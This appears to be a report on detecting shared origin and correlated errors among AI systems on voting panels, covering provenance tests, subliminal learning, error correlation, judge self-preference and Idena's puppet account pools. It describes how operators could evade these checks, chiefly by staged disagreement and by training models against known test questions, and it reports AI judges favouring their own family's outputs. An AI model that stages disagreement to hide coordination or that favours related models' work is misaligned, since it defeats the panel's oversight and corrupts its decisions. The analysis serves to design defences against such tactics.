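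The second test pairs the units of the two models twice, once with each set of weights, and measures whether the two pairings agree. If one model is a shuffled version of the other, both pairings recover the same shuffle. If the models are unrelated, there is no reason for the pairings to match. The result behaved like a p-value on the 141 unrelated pairs and was almost zero for every related pair, though it isn't guaranteed to be a p-value.

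The researchers imitated a more determined developer by replacing single layers of a fine-tuned model with new ones trained from scratch. The test still detected the link in all 32 trials, one for each layer. They did not replace every layer at once, which would take much more training but might hide the link better.

The second test can also compare models of different sizes and find the parts they share. It identified which layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model Meta had used when cutting it down to a 3-billion-parameter one. But the test cannot tell whether one model was derived from the other or both came from a common ancestor, which matters only if a panel wants to treat the two cases differently.

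A low p-value from the first test is strong evidence for counting two systems as one, because it remains valid even if one developer is dishonest. A high p-value is weaker evidence for counting them separately, since a developer may have disguised the models' shared origin.

### Tests that need only the answers

Outsiders often cannot get a model's weights, but they can send it prompts. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give a suspected parent model and its suspected child the same short, random prompts and count how often both choose the same next token (a word or part of a word). They then count how often the suspected child agrees with each of a set of unrelated control models. If it agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with any control, they conclude that one model derives from the other.

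*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) compares two models' answers to multiple-choice questions that the first model gets wrong. A shared unusual mistake is better evidence of a common origin than a shared right answer, which many models give. Scholars similarly trace the ancestry of manuscripts by the variants that copyists passed on. In one example, a fine-tuned model gave the same answer as its parent on 39 of 40 selected questions, while an unrelated model matched the parent on 10.

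A third method looks for traces of the order in which a model saw its training data. Recent examples leave stronger traces in a language model than early ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the suspect model assigns higher probability to passages that came later in another model's training. If the developer shuffled that training data at random, an independently trained model should show no such pattern.

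| Method | What the tester needs | Questions to the suspect model | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from both models and from control models | 3,000 prompts, or about 500 carefully chosen ones | 90–95% of the links it reported were real; it found 80–90% of real links |
| Zhang and colleagues | Token probabilities from one model, answers from the other | 40 questions, each with its options in several orders | Found 87.8% of real links while wrongly linking 1% of unrelated pairs |
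| Kuditipudi and colleagues | One model's training data and its order | 100,000 to 5 million tokens | p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six of more than 40 derived models |

Even a small error rate can matter on a large panel. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, so if all twenty were unrelated and the test wrongly linked 1 per cent of pairs, it would produce about two false merges. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their score as the only basis for a decision. A panel should at least ask for training records before it takes away a vote.

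As Nikolić and colleagues added prompts, their test detected more real links, but a larger share of the links it reported were false. Suppose a model agrees with its suspected parent on 52 per cent of prompts and with the closest control model on 50 per cent. The difference could easily be chance with 1,000 prompts, but it would be statistically significant with 10,000, even if it arose only because the model and its suspected parent had learned from similar data.

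The test's accuracy also depends on the choice of control models. With only four random controls on the more varied collection of models, fewer than 10 per cent of the reported links were real. If two panel members specialise in medicine, the controls should include other medical models, or the test may report a shared origin when the models only share a specialism.

Accuracy also depends on how the test is run. On Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the method from Nikolić and colleagues found only 19.4 per cent of real links at the same 1 per cent error rate. Many of those comparisons questioned the two models in different formats. When the format was the same, the best rival method found 81.6 per cent, not far behind *Stemma*. *Stemma* also stayed accurate when the researchers changed the suspect model's instructions or gave it documents to consult, so an operator could not easily hide a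 model's origin by giving it a new role.

Both teams assumed that nobody had altered the suspect model to evade the test, but someone who registers three systems to win three votes has a reason to do so. Zhang and colleagues drew their questions mainly from one public collection, so an operator could train a model to answer those questions differently. A panel could make this harder by writing its own questions and keeping them secret.

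The method from Kuditipudi and colleagues gives exact p-values, but it requires training data, which few developers publish. The researchers suggest that a developer could disclose only part of the record, such as the order in which the model saw Wikipedia articles. Documentation alone may not be enough. The researchers found that a widely used research model had almost certainly been trained on a dataset with duplicates, although its documentation listed the version without them.

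### Can a shared origin pass on a preference?

Models with a common origin may also influence each other through text that looks harmless. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with openly available models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told one copy of a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained more than correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on 10,000 of these lists without telling it about the animal. To test whether the student had picked up the preference, they asked it 50 differently worded questions, 100 times each.

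Before training, the student model named the wolf in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so in as much as 50.4 per cent of answers when questioned with its usual background instructions. Without those instructions during questioning, the figure in the same setting was only 12.9 per cent. For some animals, such as the dolphin, there was no effect.

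The original explanation is that when teacher and student begin with the same weights, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs also pushes its weights towards the teacher's. The student may then acquire traits that have nothing to do with the text. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from separate random weights, which fits this account.

Later experiments gave conflicting results about when the effect occurs. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights, and not when they trained all the weights. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer without LoRA, and between models that differed in their starting weights, training data, size or architecture. Those models had not yet had chat training, which may explain part of the difference. *Subliminal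 Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found a weaker signal between different models than within one model. A common origin probably makes such transfer easier, but a panel can't assume that separate origins prevent it.

The risk arises when one member learns from another's output. Suppose one system writes the panel's minutes for a year, and two other operators fine-tune their systems on those minutes. If all three models come from the same pretraining run, a bias in the first could spread to the other two, and nobody reading the minutes would notice. This is speculative, because the experiments tested simple preferences, such as favourite animals, not votes. A rule against training on other members' output would still be an easy precaution.

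### The European Union's one-third rule

A panel might look to the law for a definition of a new model. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained them, among other duties. In 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines on when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the indicative threshold is that the modification uses more than one third of the computing used to train the original.

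Suppose the original took 9 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, so the threshold is 3 × 10²⁴. A firm that fine-tunes the model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations stays below it. A second firm that uses 4 × 10²⁴ becomes the provider of a new model, though Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the firm's duties generally cover only the modification.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission set a high threshold so that most companies that fine-tune a model would not take on a provider's duties. That is a sensible way to assign duties, but it doesn't measure how much of the original model remains. Llemma, a mathematical model in the study by Zhu and colleagues, had further training equal to 37.5 per cent of Llama 2's training budget. That exceeds the one-third threshold, yet the weight test still linked Llemma to Llama 2 with a p-value too small to represent. Llemma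 predates the guidelines, so it shows only how the calculation would work.

The rule would also give odd results if it were used to count models. It applies only to other companies, so if the original developer used the same 4 × 10²⁴ operations for further training, the result would still be the same model. Other criteria apply when the original figure is unavailable. For ordinary general-purpose models, the threshold is then one third of 10²³ operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The first firm in the example used about sixty times that many, so it could become the provider of a new model just because the original developer had kept its figures secret.

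### Distillation, shared data and closed weights

Distillation lets a developer copy much of a model's behaviour without copying its weights. The developer collects a teacher model's answers to many prompts and trains a student model to reproduce them. Zhu and colleagues count the two models as independent by definition if the student started from its own random weights. A company could therefore distil three students from one teacher, each starting from new random weights, and all three would pass the weight test.

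Detecting distillation is harder than detecting fine-tuning. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) found that the probability a student assigns to its teacher's answers is unreliable evidence of distillation without another model for comparison. The paper's method uses such a reference model and assumes that the student had at most one teacher from a known list. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes a method that works without the teacher's weights but needs the student's. Neither method is well suited to a case where the developer used several teachers and keeps the student's weights secret.

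Shared training data causes a similar problem, because two models that learned from the same documents can behave alike even if neither copied the other. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) gives this as the reason tests based on behaviour often report distillation that never happened. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that separately trained models can resemble each other more closely than a model resembles its own fine-tuned version. The weight test avoids these false alarms, but only because it ignores training data, so two models that pass it may still have correlated errors.

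Many of the most capable models have closed weights, which only the developer can submit for testing. An auditor could run the test on the developer's premises and publish only the p-value. The developer might submit a different model from the one that votes, so the auditor should also compare both models' answers to the same questions. A panel could make this inspection a condition of holding a seat. An operator who rents its model would find this condition difficult to meet, because it cannot submit the weights itself and the developer may not want to help.

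## Comparing decision histories: when different models make the same mistakes

A panel that cannot inspect its members' weights can still examine their votes. A decision-history test can detect similarities that come from distillation or shared training data, which a test of the weights would miss. The main difficulty is deciding what to compare.

### Why agreement is a poor measure

Two accurate systems usually agree because both are right, so a high rate of agreement does not show that they make the same mistakes. If each is right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they will agree 82 per cent of the time.

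The table shows three invented pairs of systems, each with a record of 100 yes-or-no decisions.

| Pair | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Agreement | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, unrelated errors | 81 | 18 | 1 | 82% | 0 |
| Accurate, shared errors | 86 | 8 | 6 | 92% | 0.56 |
| Unreliable, shared errors | 41 | 18 | 41 | 82% | 0.64 |

The first and last pairs each agree on 82 decisions, but only the first could be independent. The systems in the last pair are each wrong half the time, so they would agree on about 50 decisions if their errors were unrelated. The second pair agrees on only ten more decisions than the first, yet it makes six joint errors instead of one.

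The last column corrects for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, take this measure from earlier work that compared image classifiers with humans:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated systems with the same accuracy would agree. For the second pair it is 0.82, so the score is (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.56. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means the two systems are always right or wrong on the same cases.

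Comparing mistakes only works when decisions have a right answer. If members vote for their principals' preferred way to divide a budget, no vote is an error, so the test can only compare preferences. Matching votes would not by themselves show that the members are dependent, because two independent principals may want the same thing.

### Independent programmers, shared faults

Software engineers faced this question long before language models existed. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several people write the same program separately, and a vote among the finished versions decides each result. The safety case assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. By the 1980s, Airbus was using two separate programs to control the wing flaps of its A310.

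In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave students at two American universities the specification of a simple anti-missile system and told them not to discuss it with each other. The students wrote 27 programs. Knight and Leveson ran each one on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

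Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99 per cent of the tests. But on 1,255 tests at least two programs failed together. The published test statistic implies that independent programs would have failed together on about 126 tests, so joint failures were about ten times as common as expected. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Measuring only how often the programs agreed would not have revealed this, because any two of them gave the same results on at least 98 per cent of tests.

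The students made the same mistakes without copying each other. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. In the early analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities.

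Knight and Leveson offered two explanations for shared mistakes. Some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Or testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. The second explanation could also apply to AI systems, since rival developers test their models on many of the same public benchmarks.

The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that N-version programming never works. Some supporters of the technique attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the idea has recently come back because language models have made extra versions cheap to write.

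### Shared mistakes in language models

The evaluation of more than 350 language models that Reid and colleagues cite is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. The 60 per cent agreement on wrong answers mentioned earlier comes from the smaller leaderboard, which had 71 models. The larger had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Agreement on wrong answers there was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent for random guessing.

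Kim and colleagues then looked for what predicted these shared errors. Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, shared more of them. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

A Google model and a model from the company Writer stood out because they gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22 per cent of the total. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models. A panel that found such a pair would have good reason to ask both developers for their training records.

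This measure works only when a question has more than one possible wrong answer. On a yes-or-no motion, two members that are both wrong must have given the same answer, so the figure is always 100 per cent. For a panel that votes yes or no, the measure has to be how often its members are wrong on the same motions.

Goel and colleagues designed a measure that handles both kinds of question. Their CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement) uses the formula for error consistency but changes what goes into it. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. For a question with *m* options, the expected agreement between two unrelated models is

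*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) ÷ (*m* − 1)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right option. With four options and both averages at 0.9, expected agreement is about 0.813. If the models actually agree on 90 per cent of questions, CAPA is about 0.46.

Observed agreement also uses probabilities where they are available. If one model gives "yes" a 51 per cent chance and another gives it 49 per cent, they will cast opposite votes even though their probabilities are almost identical. CAPA would show how slight this disagreement is, which the votes alone would not. If a panel has only the votes, CAPA equals error consistency on yes-or-no questions.

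### How many votes a panel is worth

For a whole panel, the usual summary is the effective number of votes:

effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of members and ρ is the correlation between two members' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the members always make the same errors. The formula comes from survey statistics. If each member's error has variance *v*, the average of *n* unrelated errors has variance *v* ÷ *n*. A correlation of ρ between every pair multiplies that variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. Dividing *n* by that factor gives the number of independent voters whose average would be equally precise.

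In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli of Apple measured how strongly the errors of nine models from seven families were correlated. If the average correlation is ρ, the nine models are worth 9/(1 + 8ρ) effective votes, which comes to two when ρ is about 0.44. In the main experiment, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The correlation was 0.391, which gives about 2.2 effective votes. When the models picked the better of two answers on 1,000 items, the correlation was 0.44, which gives 1.99.

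Adding judges hardly helps. As *n* grows, the effective number of independent votes approaches 1 ÷ ρ, so with ρ at 0.44 no panel could be worth more than about 2.3 votes. Going from nine judges to eighteen would add less than 0.15 of a vote.

Unanimity is also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it appears. In the main experiment, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent. The panel as a whole was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8 per cent of the time.

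The formula assumes that members have similar error rates and that every pair is equally correlated, so it can mislead when a panel contains two copies and several strangers. It also describes the precision of an average, which is not the same as the accuracy of a majority vote. At the extremes this makes little difference. Five independent members, each wrong 10 per cent of the time, have the majority error rate of about 0.9 per cent given earlier, which is the chance that three or more are wrong:

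10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

Five copies are worth one vote, and their majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

Between these extremes, the same correlation can produce very different majority error rates. Suppose five members are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and ρ is 0.5, which makes them worth 1.67 independent votes. If they behave as copies on a random half of the questions and independently on the rest, their majority is wrong about 5.4 per cent of the time. If they instead never err on easy questions but each have a 55 per cent chance of error on the hardest 18 per cent, their individual error rates and correlation are the same, but the majority is wrong about 10.8 per cent of the time, more often than a single member.

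Real panels with more effective votes can also be less accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three rival developers. Each was right on 91 to 93 per cent of the items, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together counted as 1.41 effective votes. A mixed panel of eleven strong and weak models counted as 3.83. But the majority vote of the three was right on 93.3 per cent of items, compared with 91.5 per cent for the mixed panel. People who want a panel to make correct decisions should therefore not choose its members by effective votes alone.

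### Judges that favour their own family

Models from one family may also favour each other's work when they judge it. This matters when one system checks another or when members vote on a proposal that one of them wrote.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested for favouritism on questions with objective answers. In one experiment, twelve models judged whether code would pass a series of tests, which a program could check. The measure of favouritism was how often each judge wrongly passed its own failing code, divided by how often it wrongly passed failing code from unrelated model families. A ratio of 1 would mean no favouritism. The ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 20 for GPT-5, though one large Qwen model showed no favouritism.

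GPT-5's result could arise partly because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only cases of similar difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. They also found similar favouritism towards other models in the judge's family. In a separate experiment on following instructions, using a committee of judges from five families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

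Measuring favouritism has the same problem as measuring agreement. A judge may prefer its own family's answers simply because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by having different judges assess the same answers. By the simple measure, Qwen's judge looked strongly biased and Yi's almost neutral. But Yi's answers were the weakest of the four families tested, and Yi's judge gave them 49.7 per cent support, compared with 42.1 per cent from the other three. All four judges favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

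Familiarity may explain part of the effect, since each judge could predict text from its own family much more easily. The effect was large enough to matter in close contests. Changing the mix of judges from a balanced panel changed 18.5 per cent of the outcomes.

AI judges can be biased towards models from other families that make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models and found that each gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after adjusting for accuracy. In medicine, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that judges ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places higher, in a field of eight, than other judges did. That figure includes cases where a judge ranked its own answer, so it does not show how much of the effect comes from shared family rather than self-preference.

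A panel could ask a member to abstain from judging a related model's work. It should also avoid using AI judges to produce the answer key for the decision-history test. Kim and colleagues found that when a model supplies the answers, it marks mistakes it shares with the tested model as correct. The test would then miss the errors it is meant to detect.

### How many decisions the test needs

Kohli's estimate of effective votes stabilized after about 200 to 300 shared items. Many panels would take years to decide that many motions, and some would never learn which decisions were right.

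Short records are unreliable because errors are rare. Two members that are each wrong on three of 30 motions have a 28 per cent chance of sharing at least one error by coincidence. One shared error gives a measured correlation of 0.26, and two give 0.63. A panel that merged the votes of members whose correlation reached 0.5 could therefore take a vote from an honest member because two errors happened to coincide.

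Comparing decision histories cannot show that very reliable systems fail independently, because shared failures would be too rare to measure. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 decisions and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same decision about once in 100 million. Butler and Finelli of NASA argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

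A panel can shorten the wait by giving every member a few hundred test questions with known answers. This also creates a record for new members and for old members whose operators have changed the model. The questions should resemble the panel's real work, because error correlations differ between tasks. In Kohli's main experiment, for example, same-family pairs had only slightly more correlated errors than other pairs, but the gap was much wider among the judges of product data described earlier.

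Mistakes in the answer key can also make independent systems look related. Suppose two systems are each right 95 per cent of the time, with unrelated errors, but the key is wrong on 5 per cent of the questions. Both systems will usually answer those questions correctly and be marked wrong. The measured correlation between their errors will be about 0.45, enough to make a panel of nine independent systems look like two. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that adding errors to the key made little difference for a panel of weaker judges. The effect is larger for accurate systems, because mistakes in the key can outnumber their own.

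### Staged disagreement

Staging disagreement on unimportant votes can hide even a perfect correlation. Suppose two systems with the same operator have voted on 200 motions, and both were wrong on the same ten and right on the rest. Their errors are perfectly correlated. If the operator had told each system to vote wrongly on another 30 motions, choosing different ones for each, each would have been wrong on 40 motions, but they would still have shared only ten errors. The correlation would have fallen to about 0.06, making the systems look independent on paper.

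The operator loses nothing if it picks motions that the other members will decide anyway. When a payment to its own subsidiary comes up, both systems vote yes. The test averages over the whole record, so one coordinated vote among 200 barely changes the result.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* shows that this can also happen without a dishonest operator. When errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation could fall even as the majority's decisions became less reliable.

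A panel could require a minimum level of accuracy, which would limit how many wrong votes an operator can stage. With a floor of 90 per cent, each system in the example could make only ten staged errors, and the correlation would stay at 0.44. But honest models from rival developers are often that similar, so the result would not prove anything. The panel could also give more weight to close votes and large payments, where faking disagreement would hurt the operator more. There are few such votes, however, so the record would again be small. A control test is a better defence, because the operator can change the systems' instructions regardless of how they have voted.

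### Better systems make more similar mistakes

Honest systems may become harder to tell apart as they improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and its cause is not yet clear. The study used only multiple-choice questions.

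Any fixed threshold for error correlation is risky. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also tested two versions of one small Qwen model that differed only in the random seed used for their extra training, and their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. A rule that merged systems above 0.5 would probably be wrong in both cases, treating the three rivals as one voter and the two near-copies as two.

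A high correlation is therefore a poor reason to take away a model's vote, but it can justify asking about ownership, instructions or training records, as with the Google and Writer models. On questions of fact, it should also make the panel less confident in a unanimous result.

### Remedies and their costs

The most useful remedy is the set of test questions with known answers, which would let the panel measure both accuracy and shared errors. Experts would have to write and check the questions. The panel would need to keep them secret, as in a provenance test, and replace them regularly.

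Choosing more varied panel members helps a little. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective votes and raised its majority accuracy from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent. However, this gives votes to weaker models, which may do harm if they outnumber the strong ones on an important question.

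The panel could also keep its members and count their votes differently. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* proposes weights that account for correlation, and shows that methods which assume independence can pick the wrong answer. Kohli's results are less encouraging, as the reliable methods closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters. A method based on correlations closed about 21 per cent on one task but did worse than a simple majority on another. With such weights, an operator would also gain by staging disagreement.

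When the main danger is approving a bad proposal, a few objections could be enough to block it. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore, reports that most AI checkers approved nearly everything, right or wrong, and that majority voting helped only marginally. Flagging an output when even a few checkers objected worked much better. But if five independent checkers each wrongly object to 10 per cent of good proposals, letting a single objection block a proposal would stop 41 per cent of the good ones. Requiring two objections would reduce that to about 8 per cent, though any operator with two systems could then block any proposal.

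Adding a person to a panel may bring more independence than adding another model. Kohli estimated that ten people judging the same items were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice as many as the nine models, although the method treated all the people as interchangeable. People would also be slower and more expensive, so a panel might use them only for large payments and decisions that are hard to reverse.

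## Distinct people, one controller: the Idena identity network

Adding people to a panel makes its votes more independent only if those people decide for themselves. Idena, a blockchain network launched in August 2019, set out to give every verified human one account, one vote and one share of the rewards. It required "proof of personhood", meaning evidence that each account belongs to a different human. This check mostly worked, yet by May 2022 just 23 operators controlled about 40 per cent of the accounts, according to *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024). Nikulin founded Idena, and he and Berman hold its tokens, but much of the paper's evidence comes from public transaction records.

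### How Idena checked its members

At each ceremony, members all had to solve puzzles called FLIPs at the same time. Each puzzle showed four pictures in two orders, only one of which told a story, such as someone mixing flour into a dough, frying it and making pancakes. Members had two minutes to solve six puzzles made by other members. An account gained a vote after two ceremonies and full "human" status after four. Members had to return every one to three weeks, because they could lose their accounts if they missed or failed ceremonies.

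The shared starting time limited how many accounts one person could hold. Ford (2020) explains in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* that if people can choose when to take a test, nobody can tell two honest people from one person who takes it twice. Anecdotally, a very fast solver at Idena's ceremonies might manage two accounts, or in rare cases three.

Idena also discouraged members from selling their accounts. Anyone who knows an account's private key, the secret code that authorises its transactions, can control the account. The network locked 20 per cent of each account's earnings as a stake, and withdrawing the stake closed the account. A seller who kept a copy of the key could withdraw the stake right after the sale, leaving the buyer with a closed account.

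Ohlhaver and colleagues report that bots did not succeed in creating accounts between August 2019 and May 2022, the period they studied. The puzzles, called FLIPs, may be less effective now. In *FLIP Reasoning Challenge*, Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer (2025) tested AI models on old FLIPs. The best single model got 77.9 per cent right and a combination of fifteen got 85.2 per cent, compared with 95.3 per cent for humans. The best single model therefore passed the 75 per cent Idena requires for the status that carries a vote, but not the 92 per cent required for "human" status. Newer models are much stronger. However, the puzzles tested dated from before 2022, when Idena began adding noise to the pictures to confuse image recognition.

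### Members without their own keys

Idena grew to more than 6,000 accounts in its first 18 months. Its transaction records began to show groups of accounts sending their rewards to the same wallet at the same moment. The money then went to exchanges and never came back. Altered versions of Idena's software also appeared. They let people take the tests but hid their private keys from them. In December 2020 a Russian operator told Idena's team about running a "human pool". The operator had found more than 500 people who would attend the ceremonies, or find others to attend, in return for local currency.

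Ohlhaver and colleagues call this puppeteering. They call a puppet "strong" if the person doesn't know that the account has a key, and "semi-strong" if the person has the key but shares it without understanding what it is for.

The business was profitable because Idena's rewards were high compared with wages in some countries. From January 2020 to May 2022, an account earned between $1.60 and $98 per ceremony period, with a median of $14. Operators paid their members outside the blockchain, so the amounts are mostly unknown. The study assumes they paid local median wages, estimated at $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, for about 15 minutes of work per ceremony. On those assumptions, an Indonesian member would receive 18 cents of a $14 reward, and the operator would keep $13.82 before costs. Even with a reward of $1.60, an operator in Russia could pay the member 55 cents and keep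 about a dollar.

Some operators said they were providing a service. To earn the full rewards, a member had to keep a node (a computer running the network's software) online, install updates and exchange tokens for cash. An operator could do this for hundreds of people at once, and some members who had left a pool reportedly came back. The transaction records could not show whether an operator was collecting a voluntary fee or exploiting members, because both look the same on a blockchain.

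Idena put watermarks on the test pages to warn members, but the pools kept growing. Ohlhaver and colleagues suggest that some members could not read the warnings or had no reason to pay attention, and that operators could easily replace anyone who did.

### Pools in the open

In March 2021 Idena let accounts join a pool openly, an arrangement it called delegation. Each pool ran one node and had one vote, however many accounts it contained. The operator received the members' spendable rewards, decided how much to pass on, and could close their accounts and take their stakes, all without their private keys. The community hoped to make the pools visible and to remove any practical reason for members to hand over their keys.

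Delegation also made large pools much cheaper to run, because an operator with 500 accounts no longer needed 500 nodes. *IIP-5*, a proposal to change Idena's rules, gives the cost of renting a server for one node as $7 to $10 a month (midenaio, 2022). At that price, running one node instead of 500 would have cut the operator's monthly bill from at least $3,500 to $10 or less.

The network peaked at 15,778 accounts in April 2022. Over the preceding year, the share of accounts outside any pool had fallen from about 62 per cent to less than a third. The table shows approximate figures for 7 May 2022.

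| Type of account | Share of accounts | Share of rewards | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside any pool | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| In small "family" pools | 12% | 12% | 9% |
| In pools of more than 15 accounts | 61% | 70% | 2% |

Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts. They concluded from payments between some of these pools that 23 operators ran all 31. Those operators controlled about 40 per cent of Idena's accounts and 48 per cent of its rewards. The three largest (one Russian, one Indonesian and one of unknown origin) had 19 per cent of accounts and 24 per cent of rewards. Idena had about 15,000 accounts in May, but only about 4,600 decision-makers if each pool counts as one.

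### How sure the evidence is

The best evidence that operators held members' keys is the timing of transactions. In all 31 pools, groups of accounts joined or closed at the same moment or one right after another, although each account had to authorise these steps with its own key. Hundreds of people acting separately would be very unlikely to produce that pattern. An operator could instead have gathered the members and told them when to click, but would still have been directing them.

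Accounts in almost every pool also sent the operator rewards they had earned before joining, when the operator had apparently done nothing for them. The study also found that operators kept their members' rewards and received the stakes of closed accounts, but these signs are weaker because delegation allowed operators to do both without a key. Receiving a stake is evidence of key access only if the account itself ordered the closure and then passed the money on.

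The conclusion that 23 operators ran the 31 pools is less certain. The Russian operator openly admitted to running several pools. In other cases, the main evidence is that money moved between pools, which could also happen if separate operators paid each other. The researchers checked the pools by hand and did not trace every transfer, so they may have missed other links. An operator could also have run accounts that belonged to no pool and looked independent.

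Showing that members were puppets instead of customers is harder still. Ohlhaver and colleagues note that nobody advertised a key-keeping service, and they found no lawsuits against operators and no complaints from members on Idena's forums. They add that the large pools grew suddenly and that the known ones were in countries where members would have struggled to take an operator to court. The lack of lawsuits and complaints is weak evidence, because an unpaid member might complain to the recruiter and never have heard of the forum. The operators' own statements are stronger evidence. Those who ran about 14 per cent of all accounts said they paid people to attend ceremonies. An Egyptian operator shared a video of children taking part, though that pool may also have had willing adult members.

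Someone who holds the keys to 500 voting accounts can cast 500 votes, whether the members are children, employees or satisfied clients. Their consent affects whether the operator wronged them, but a control test would count one decision-maker in every case.

### Distinct is not the same as separate

Idena's ceremonies could show that 500 different people had taken part, but not that each of them would decide how to vote. Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020) judged in *Who Watches the Watchmen?* that Idena successfully provided proof of personhood. Later events are consistent with that judgement, because the large pools consisted mostly of real people.

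The researchers distinguish two kinds of resistance to Sybil attacks. *De jure* resistance keeps out bots and duplicate accounts. *De facto* resistance would also deal with humans who act on someone else's instructions, which the researchers regard as the same problem as preventing collusion.

When a network succeeds in ensuring that each account belongs to a different person, checking whether one party controls several accounts can become more pressing. Idena had made it risky to buy an account and hard to fake one, so the cheapest way to gain extra accounts was to pay people for their time. Other systems have the same weakness. *SoK* (2023), a review of ways to tell real users from fake ones, warns that anyone with enough money can buy verified users' credentials or trick users into handing them over.

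### The threat of collapse

By May 2022 the pools threatened the network's survival. Large operators sold their tokens as soon as they received them, which pushed down the price. Members outside the pools earned less and had less reason to keep their nodes running. With fewer independent nodes, Idena was easier to take over. In July midenaio wrote that about 40 nodes represented 8,000 accounts.

Giving each pool only one vote protected Idena for a time. Members outside the pools had 89 per cent of the votes, so they could change the rules against the wishes of operators who had far more accounts. But a pool could get its votes back by releasing its accounts. If the 23 operators had released their roughly 6,000 accounts, and all of those had qualified to vote, they would have held about 57 per cent of the votes.

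Zen pointed out this danger in *IIP-3* (February 2022), when released accounts regained their votes immediately. Ohlhaver and colleagues describe a waiting time of three ceremony periods, added later, and they saw no pool attempt the manoeuvre. The operators apparently valued the savings from sharing a node more than the votes. If votes controlled a large fund, operators would have a stronger reason to keep their pools hidden.

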